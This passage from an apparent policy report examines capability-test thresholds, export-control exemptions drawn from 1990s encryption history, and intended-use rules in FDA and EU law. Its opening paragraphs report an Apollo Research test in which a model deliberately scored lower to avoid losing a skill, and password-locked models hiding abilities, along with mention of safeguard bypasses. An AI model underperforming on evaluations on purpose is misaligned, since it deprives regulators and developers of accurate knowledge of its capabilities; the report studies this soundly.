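The rule allows ten attempts, so it would probably leave this model out, but an attacker who can make fifty would get into nearly every network. A drafter can specify test conditions in the rule that resemble a well-funded attacker's, with good tools and a realistic budget. The drafter can also set the level below the point of real danger, to leave room for better tools. Both steps bring more harmless models under the rule. Since tools improve after a model's release, the rule also needs to require new tests of old models.

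Some models may score below their ability on a test. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find out, as it prepared for an arithmetic test, that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored high. Its accuracy fell from 99 per cent to 34 per cent. Apollo had planted the incentive, and nobody has shown that a model concealed a dangerous ability from a regulator this way. Still, a rule that imposes burdens on models with high scores gives both developers and models a similar incentive to keep scores low.

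Testers can respond by training the model on the task before they measure it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few good worked examples were often enough to bring the ability back. The method requires permission to retrain the model, which an outside tester may not have. It also requires good examples, which nobody can supply for a task that no human can do.

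The June episode left unresolved whether to test a model as customers receive it or with its safeguards removed. A model that refuses every request for attack code will score close to zero until someone finds a way around the refusals. It is safer to test the model without safeguards and separately measure how much skill and time it takes to defeat them. If officials had done this before Fable 5 went on sale, they would have known what capabilities a bypass would expose. The objection is that a rule based on this test would also cover models whose safeguards work well. This is a minor problem if covered models face a 30-day preview, but a serious one if they need a licence.

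Test results also come only after the developer has paid for the training. The usual remedy is to test partly trained versions and project the results forward. Anthropic's 2024 policy combined measures of compute and capability. It called for a full assessment once a model represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. Under this approach, the developer uses compute to decide when to test and the test results to decide what to do next. Officials who prefer to receive nearly finished models lose part of the benefit of early testing. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to the public, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

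The last difficulty is that the threshold is secret, so a developer cannot apply it alone. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Encryption exporters were in much the same position before 1992, when they asked officials about one product after another. There are good reasons for secrecy, since developers could train their models on published test questions, and the questions might show attackers which techniques the NSA considers most useful. The order addresses the uncertainty by letting a developer ask whether its model qualifies. That may suit a large American company, but a foreign one would have to submit its model to an American intelligence agency.

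The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. These checks would help catch the NSA's mistakes, but a small AI laboratory would still not know where the threshold was. Officials could address that by publishing the types of task, some sample questions and the passing score, while keeping the real questions secret, as examination boards do. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be an obvious publisher. But in June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that the centre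 had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

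## Exemptions for mass-market products and published code

Key length, function and measured capability describe the product itself, but the encryption rules also contain two exemptions that depend on who can obtain it. One covers products on general sale, and the other covers code that its author has published. Both assume that officials gain nothing by controlling what any foreigner can already get. That holds only where the law allows the sale or publication in the first place, and in the 1990s American programmers and officials were fighting over that permission.

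### Products on general sale

The Wassenaar states put the mass-market exemption in a "Cryptography Note", which the American rules copy. A product qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- Shops, websites or mail-order firms sell it to the public from stock, without restriction.
- The user cannot easily change its encryption.
- The user can install it without substantial help from the supplier.
- The maker gives officials the technical details if they ask.

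The product must also be of potential interest to a wide range of people and businesses, and a buyer must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. A foreign ministry could anonymously buy a product that meets these conditions. A licence requirement can still stop a sale when the supplier installs each system itself or quotes a price only after a meeting, because that supplier can turn a buyer away.

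Some of the conditions are matters of degree. According to *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill needed to use the product, the sales channels, the typical customer and whether the supplier excludes anyone. Products sold only to businesses can qualify. The British guidance, *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018), compares customisation to buying a car. A buyer who chooses the paint colour is still buying a generally available product, but one who orders a bespoke engine is not. A high price does not rule a product out, and officials compare it with the price of similar products.

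A mass-market product moves from the main encryption entries to 5A992 or 5D992, and its maker then needs a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A firm can therefore change a product's legal category by changing how it sells the product, without changing the code. But network infrastructure and digital forensic tools, which extract data from seized devices, cannot qualify for the exemption however widely a firm sells them.

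Regulators reduced the paperwork in stages. From 2010, makers could classify most products themselves without the 30-day review if they registered and sent a yearly report. A March 2021 rule ended the reports for most mass-market products, according to *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Another law firm's memo, *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, explains that makers must still report certain components and programs that qualify only because they are part of a mass-market product.

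### Published source code

Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the machine instructions that a computer produces from it. Published source code fails the second mass-market condition because anyone who has it can change the encryption, so it needed its own exemption.

Most published software has always been outside the export rules. But when President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, the government kept published encryption software under control. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still includes the justification that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it conveys.

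In January 2000 the government let anyone export published encryption source code without a review. The author only had to email officials a copy or the web address. Authors still could not knowingly send code to embargoed countries such as Iran, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it, even if someone there downloaded it.

BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) extended the exemption to object code, covering free mass-market programs and programs compiled from published source code. The bureau reasoned that no rule stopped a firm from making such software public, and that once it was public any foreigner could download it, so removing the controls would have "no effect on export control policy". This reasoning depends on publication being legal, because a control would have had a purpose if the law had still forbidden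 publication.

Since March 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify officials only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means unpublished methods that no standards body has approved.

### The book and the disk

Before 2000, US rules could allow code to be exported in one form but control the same code as a weapon in another. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with 128-bit keys. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges.

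MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The government did not try to stop it, since a ban on exporting books would have been very hard to defend under the First Amendment. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of version 5.0 in a set of books of more than 6,000 pages, with check digits to help catch scanning errors. Volunteers in Europe bought the books, scanned them and corrected the errors. The work took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours and produced a version of PGP that foreigners could use without anyone having broken American law.

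Philip Karn, an engineer, had tested the distinction in 1994, when he asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption algorithms, needed an export licence. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, which the department classed as a munition. It argued that the disk was not an exact copy of the book, because each program was in its own file and a user could easily compile it.

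A disk does save effort, as the department said, because a reader of the book has to type in the code or scan it. But that takes a few days and has to be done only once, after which the code can be copied with no further effort. The extra work might deter a casual user but not a foreign company or government. When the Commerce Department took over the controls in 1996, it exempted printed code and reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan, but it never used that right.

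### Code as speech

Karn sued, and a judge ruled against him in March 1996. The judge assumed that source code could be speech but held that the government was regulating it for reasons unrelated to its message. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. The 2000 exemption then made the dispute pointless before any court reached a final ruling.

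Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge was more successful for a time. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it and discuss it with other cryptographers. The State Department said this required a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to court review. The ruling covered only source code, and the judges declined to say that all software is speech.

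That opinion has no legal force. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the trial judge dismissed the case because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but might need one for an electronic copy. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, a holding that still stands. But the court also said that because code performs functions as well as expressing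 ideas, the government may restrict it if the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back for a decision under the new rules, and no court went on to decide whether the encryption controls met this standard.

Bernstein and Junger are weaker support for AI developers than people often suppose. Controls on AI models could revive the constitutional argument, as CEPA expected, but the Sixth Circuit protected source code because people read it, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A developer could reply that researchers share weights to communicate findings, but no court has tested that argument. Even if weights counted as speech, the government could still control them by meeting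 the Sixth Circuit's standard. It might find a real harm easier to show for a model that breaks into computers than for Snuffle, the encryption program in Bernstein.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's moving floor

The first American control on model weights kept the exemption for published material and added a new version of the reasoning behind it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would generally refuse licences except for exports to 18 allied countries. Companies based in those countries could often receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered foreign developers who had trained such models on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict customers abroad from using a model through an app or over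 the internet, the kind of access that the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 cut off.

The control did not apply to weights that their developer had published. It also exempted models built from published weights unless the further training was substantial, generally more than a quarter of the total. For example, if a firm took a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be above the threshold, but the new model would be exempt because the firm had added only 18 per cent of the total. If the firm had added 5 × 10^25, or 36 per cent, the rule would have covered the new model.

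The exemption for closed models was more unusual. The bureau argued that a spy would have no reason to steal a closed model weaker than the best published one. The rule therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was either 10^26 operations or the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was larger. The number needed to match could rise but not fall, because the bureau wanted developers to be certain that better methods would not bring exempt models back under control.

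Suppose a company publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The threshold for closed models rises to 3 × 10^26. A year later researchers publish better methods, and matching the same model now takes only 10^26. The threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, so a developer who uses the new methods can train a closed model with 2.9 × 10^26 operations and export it freely, although it is far stronger than anything published. Secret methods would widen the gap further, and the bureau noted that closed developers got more capability from the same compute because they had such methods.

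The floor was meant to track capability but was measured in compute, so it had the same faults as other compute thresholds. The bureau did improve on other compute rules by counting some of the compute behind generated training data. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the compute used to train that model. A small model trained with 10^25 operations, largely on the answers of a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26, would have counted as at least 2.1 × 10^26. Other compute thresholds would count little or none of the closed model's training. The rule would have been difficult to enforce, since a developer who secretly copied a rival's model would be unlikely to report it.

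Under the exemption for published weights, a developer could post a covered model's weights online for everyone, but needed a licence, which it would probably not get, to send them privately to one hospital in Brazil. The two-step reasoning of 2011 explains why copies should not be controlled after publication, but not why the first publication should be allowed. The bureau allowed it because no published model was known to have passed 10^26 operations, the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones, and small research groups and businesses benefited from published models. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

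The Diffusion Rule never operated, but it was still legally in effect in May 2026, a year after the Commerce Department had said it would not enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not completed the procedure for repealing it. The department repealed the rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the new rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for exports of such chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

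### The argument from encryption history

Opponents of AI export controls often cite encryption. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the encryption controls of the 1990s a cautionary tale, according to CEPA. Opponents usually argue that those controls failed because copying software is free, foreigners had equivalent products, and encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and that AI controls must fail for the same reasons. It is less clear that the encryption controls failed, since the 40-bit limit probably kept much ordinary traffic readable for several years. The three premises also apply to AI to different degrees.

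Model weights are easy to copy. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can recall a published model. Khawam (2026) accepts this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Encryption had hardly any chokepoints, because one capable programmer with a personal computer could write DES from a published description. Training a model with 10^26 operations, however, takes thousands of advanced chips. The November rule acts on these chips, which can't be copied as easily as weights.

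Easy copying is a reason to control the weights of closed models more strictly, as the bureau argued in 2025. A thief needs to succeed only once, so the bureau planned to refuse most licences. The mass-market reasoning is also weaker for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Claude Fable 5 was on general sale in June 2026, but Anthropic could still withdraw it from every customer at once, which Netscape could not have done with a browser already on people's computers.

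A rival can still distill a closed model without having its weights. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distill Claude, according to Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). This is Anthropic's own accusation against a competitor. If it is accurate, copying a closed model takes effort and leaves traces that PGP's users did not leave, which gives the seller a chance to stop it.

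Foreign equivalents are harder to judge for AI than for encryption. A DES program written in Australia was exactly as strong as one written in California, whereas foreign AI models are close to American ones but not equal. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a combined index of benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best American models on sale, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, may also differ from the lag on general benchmarks.

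Defenders of controls answer that a delay of a few months can be useful. The Diffusion Rule was meant to create a delay. The bureau set its chip allowances for approved data centre operators in many countries so that their clusters would be about 12 months behind the largest, and said this staged spread would leave time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards. A delay helps if software makers use it to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. It would have done little for the NSA, which would have lost access to encrypted messages as soon as the delay ended. But software makers can repair less in a shorter delay, and three months is a short time to repair the software of hospitals and power companies.

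Defenders also argue that the foreign models partly depend on American ones. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, people speculated that it had trained the model on the output of American systems. An Atlantic Council article notes that American companies blame such copying for much of China's progress. If they are right, better control of access would slow the foreign models' progress. The present controls are easy to avoid. The article cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the law allows. It compares this with the spyware industry, where the Israeli firm QuaDream set up a company abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The article thus also argues from history, but for wider controls. It proposes checking who ultimately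 owns a customer, following key people when they move between firms, and getting allies to adopt the same rules.

The claim that the product mainly protects its users applies least well to AI. Encryption keeps a user's own messages private, and it harms others mostly by withholding evidence from the police and intelligence agencies. A model that finds software flaws helps people exploit them as well as repair them. The bureau also pointed out that access to a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove. Publishing PGP raised no such concern because it had none.

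AI does protect many of its users, however, and controls take that protection away. The bureau cited defence against cyberattacks among the subjects that researchers study with open weights. A licence requirement that keeps a strong model from foreign attackers also keeps it from foreign hospitals, just as the 40-bit limit left foreign bank customers exposed to thieves. The bureau weighed this trade-off in January 2025 and exempted published weights, when it considered the best of them clearly weaker than the best closed models. If that gap narrows, the bureau's reasons for the exemption become weaker, because published models would then carry nearly the same risks as the closed models that the rule controlled.

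## Intended use as the test for medical software

American medical device law depends mainly on how the maker intends a product to be used, whereas the mass-market exemption depends on who can buy it. Two identical programs can therefore have different legal status. In its 2013 guidance on mobile apps, the FDA gave the example of an app that turns on a phone's light. The app is a medical device if the developer promotes it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the developer offers it for seeing in the dark.

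### Proving what a product is for

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if it meets four conditions:

- It is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, or a part or accessory of one.
- Its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or any function of the body.
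- It does not work mainly through chemical action in the body, as most drugs do.
- It is not one of the software functions that Congress has excluded.

Risk and accuracy play no part in the definition. The FDA considers them later, when it decides how much evidence a device needs.

The FDA's regulations equate intended use with the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer this intent from what the firm says about the product and how it designs and distributes it, without having to find out what an executive privately thought. For example, a firm that sells its monitor only to heart clinics has given evidence of a medical purpose, even if it never mentions disease. Since 2021, under the regulations, if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from review before sale, the maker's knowledge that doctors use it in some other way does not by itself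 prove that the maker intends that use. This protection does not expressly extend to products that need authorisation and lack it.

In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the American, European and Japanese authorities, agreed on a definition of "software as a medical device". It is software that its maker intends for one or more medical purposes and that performs them without being part of a hardware medical device. An app that diagnoses skin cancer from a phone photograph meets this definition, even though the phone itself is not a medical device. The program that runs an infusion pump does not meet it, because the program is part of the pump.

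In 2014, the forum added a grid that sorts such software into four categories, with IV having the greatest impact on patients. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the medical decision.

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
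| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that reads brain scans to decide how to treat an acute stroke belongs in category IV. If its maker offered the same analysis only as background information for the doctor, the software would drop to category II. The maker's own description of the product determines its place on the grid, so a maker can lower the category by claiming less. The FDA kept its own three device classes instead of adopting the grid.

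### Four decades of moving the boundary

The FDA's 1987 draft policy was its first attempt to state which software it would regulate. The draft would have exempted software if a competent person could step in before its output affected a patient. Congress later revived this idea in a narrower form for software used by clinicians. The FDA never finished the policy and withdrew it in 2005 because medical software had become too varied and complex for it.

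The 2013 guidance on mobile apps replaced a single principle with three groups. The FDA would regulate apps that controlled a medical device, such as an insulin pump, or turned a phone into one, for instance by attaching electrodes to record the heart's electrical activity. Apps in the second group might meet the legal definition of a device but posed little risk, such as those that helped people with asthma track their inhaler use. The agency announced enforcement discretion for these, meaning it chose not to enforce the rules even where they applied. Apps in the third group, which included medical dictionaries and billing programs, were not devices.

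Congress moved part of this boundary into statute in December 2016. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded five kinds of software function from the definition of a device:

- administrative support for health care facilities
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease
- electronic patient records, under certain conditions
- storing, transferring or displaying test results and other device data
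- some recommendations to health professionals.

The FDA can bring software in the last three groups, but not the first two, back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

The healthy lifestyle exclusion overlapped with the FDA's July 2016 policy on "general wellness" products, which the agency revised in September 2019 to reflect the new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), wellness software with no connection to disease is outside the statute, while the FDA's policy offers only enforcement discretion to wellness hardware and to software whose maker links healthy habits to a particular disease.

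Whether a product qualifies depends largely on how its maker describes it. A firm may say that its product helps people reach a healthy weight, but not that it treats obesity. It may also say that tracking sleep, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with" anxiety, because doctors generally accept the connection. The product must also be low risk, so a laser for rejuvenating skin does not qualify even if its maker mentions only self-esteem.

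### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025 WHOOP, a Boston company that sells a screenless fitness band, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, a user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and the band then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. The company said the feature helped people understand how their bodies responded to training, stress and poor sleep. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* reproduces WHOOP's disclaimer that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose or manage any condition.

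WHOOP told the FDA that the healthy lifestyle exclusion covered its blood pressure feature. The FDA rejected that argument in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). Its main reason was that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller says about it. The agency also cited WHOOP's website, which promised "medical-grade" insights, and the app, which showed each reading on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange. It wrote that the disclaimers could not outweigh that design and that some customers were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

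The letter also argued that blood pressure estimates are not low risk. A person with hypertension who gets falsely low readings may feel reassured. If a doctor then measures a high value, they may both blame nerves about being in the clinic, and the patient may go untreated until a stroke or heart attack. Officials offered no evidence that WHOOP's readings were inaccurate.

The first argument is too broad. If any measurement that doctors use in diagnosis made a product a device, fitness trackers would be devices too. Doctors use heart rate this way: a resting rate above 100 beats a minute is an accepted threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. Yet the FDA had long treated heart rate tracking during exercise as a wellness function. The argument about harm is better, because hypertension often has no symptoms, so the patient may have no other warning. But it concerns the consequences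 of a wrong reading, not the purpose for which WHOOP sold the band. In effect, the agency was applying a function test under the name of intended use.

The letter also fit poorly with government policy. Less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and had named WHOOP among them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In September the FDA went further and announced that blood pressure products fell outside its wellness policy because they were neither solely for wellness nor low risk (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*).

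Four months later the FDA reversed that position. Its *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, allows a sensor that does not pierce the skin to report blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose as a wellness product. The maker must intend the readings solely for wellness and must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device. The product must not prompt specific medical action, and if its values look like those doctors use, the maker must have validated them. One of the agency's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, much like WHOOP's product.

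The law firm DLA Piper did not expect the change to help WHOOP. Its *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) noted that blood pressure monitors remained on the list of regulated products and concluded that the FDA did not appear to be giving up its position. But on 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cites both the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, without describing those changes.

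WHOOP's chief executive welcomed the outcome, but the FDA did not accept the company's argument that the feature was not a device. The agency said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the device rules against the modified version, which leaves the statutory question open. It can withdraw enforcement discretion later, as DLA Piper points out, and the letter does not cover further changes to the feature.

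### One sensor, several answers

Under the 2026 policy, how the FDA treats a given sensor depends on what its maker claims it does. The following cases come from the guidance and from an FDA town hall about it.

| Product | What the maker says or shows | Within the wellness policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband that estimates blood pressure optically | Validated readings, presented with sleep and recovery | Yes |
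| The same wristband | Readings are "medical grade", or help manage hypertension | No |
| Wristband that tracks resting heart rate | The rate has been high for days, and the user should see a doctor if this is unexpected | Yes |
| The same wristband | The rate has passed 100 beats a minute, which indicates tachycardia | No |
| Glucose sensor with tiny needles | For learning how food affects the body, and not for people with diabetes | No, because it pierces the skin |

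The FDA also counts colours and sounds as claims if they mark a reading as abnormal. Makers of other wellness products can link healthy habits to a disease, but FDA official Aneesh Deoras explained at the town hall that this category excludes products that sense bodily measurements. For example, a band that estimates blood pressure cannot mention hypertension, although a breathing app can mention migraine.

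The covered and uncovered wristbands can contain the same sensor and produce the same errors. The claim still affects the risk of harm somewhat, since a patient is less likely to adjust medication based on a product sold for workouts. But a person with hypertension can buy that product too, and the false reassurance that worried the FDA in 2025 would be just as dangerous. The validation requirement is meant to address this risk. Deoras said the policy sets no specific requirements for validation, and the agency may ask for a summary of the evidence if a firm doesn't publish it.

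Danzis and Dworkin (2026) point out in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* that a maker must validate values that resemble clinical ones, but loses the exemption if it advertises clinical accuracy. The intended use test therefore discourages the firm with the best evidence from sharing it with customers, who then have trouble distinguishing its band from a worse one.

### Chatbots that give medical advice

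A blood pressure band has a few functions, so officials can compare each one with the maker's claims. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain through the same text box, and its developer typically adds a notice telling people not to use it for medical advice. On the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2014 risk grid, a single conversation could move from category I to category IV depending on the user's next question.

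Gary Weissman, a critical care doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues tested whether instructions could keep such a model outside the device definition. In Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, they used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and must therefore give only supporting information to a health professional and never a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. Each model then received three requests in turn:

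1. a question about preventive care
2. a question about an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose
3. a plea from a user who claimed to be an intern who did not know what to do.

The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 responses per model to each request. They then repeated the experiment with longer instructions that included 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance on decision support.

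| Request | Instructions | GPT-4, device-like | Llama-3, device-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Short | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | With 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | Short | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea | With 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Neither model gave device-like advice in its final answers about preventive care, though with the short instructions Llama-3 sometimes produced such advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, GPT-4 always gave device-like advice despite the instructions, and Llama-3 did so about half the time. The 48 examples did not change the overall rates.

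The study shows that developers could not reliably confine those models to a permitted purpose through instructions. It does not show that the models were devices, because that legal status depends on the maker's intent, which the researchers deliberately did not address. They tested only two models, both long since superseded, and they acknowledge that other prompts might have worked better. The instructions were also an odd standard for success, because a model that obeyed them would have refused to tell a bystander to give naloxone, the standard emergency drug for an opioid overdose.

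The paper describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its examples. Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding, so the examples, if anything, strengthen the case for oversight.

A disclaimer may not protect the developer, since officials in the WHOOP letter gave the product's design more weight than its disclaimer. The comparison with WHOOP works best for products built around health, such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026 as a part of ChatGPT devoted to health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care, which would make it an unregulated device. The WHOOP reasoning is harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot,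 because the developer did not design it to produce any particular medical output. Neither product would qualify for the Cures Act exemption for clinicians' software, which does not cover advice to patients.

The FDA has not taken a position on that argument. In November 2025 its digital health advisers discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, speakers warned that people were turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claimed to be therapists. The two guidance documents the agency issued in January 2026, on wellness and on decision support, did not address medical chatbots. By the autumn the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI, and commercial chatbots remained outside its oversight.

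FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents a discussion paper that the agency published in August 2026. The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a product acts and how serious a wrong output would be, much as the 2014 grid does. Because nobody can test every possible answer, the FDA is considering competency assessments modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, together with closer monitoring after sale. The agency lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But the paper concerns products that are already medical devices, proposes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

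The FDA had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Commenters disagreed about scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would mean regulating these products by how people actually use them instead of by their intended use.

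The intended-use test influences what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Developers choose administrative tasks or follow-up under established guidelines because those do not trigger device rules. To that extent the definition is working, since firms are avoiding the riskier uses until they know the requirements. However, patients can still ask a general chatbot to diagnose symptoms such as chest pain.

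### The EU's list of uses

The European Union also built its AI Act around intended use. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposed its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, as much medical software does, or a safety component of such a product. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list, which in the final Act covers eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and essential services. The listed uses include scoring people's credit and ranking emergency patients. A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural step, and does not profile people.

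The Act defines intended purpose as the use stated in the developer's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Unlike the FDA's rule, this definition does not mention the circumstances in which a firm distributes its product, so a European developer may get more protection from a carefully written manual.

A list of uses works when each system has only one or a few uses. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and nobody could say in advance which listed uses it would fall under. If legislators had treated every general-purpose model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, the law would have covered nearly everything built on one. If they had waited for a developer to declare a listed purpose, the law might never have applied to the developer. The final Act of 2024 therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models,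 with duties that apply regardless of use and further duties for models with systemic risk.

The two parts connect when a business uses a general system for a listed purpose. If a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, the company takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients could become responsible for its documentation, testing and human oversight. American device law covers this situation less explicitly. The rule does not help a patient who asks the same chatbot for a diagnosis at home.

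Medical developers in Europe face a related problem even when they declare a purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that EU device law expects a manufacturer to define, estimate and reduce the risks of a specific product. That is difficult for a company that adapts a general-purpose model, because the model keeps its general abilities after the adaptation.

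The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that firms need were not ready. In spring 2026 the Parliament and the Council both backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Although the high-risk duties were drafted first, they would then take effect more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models.

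### When a use test fits AI

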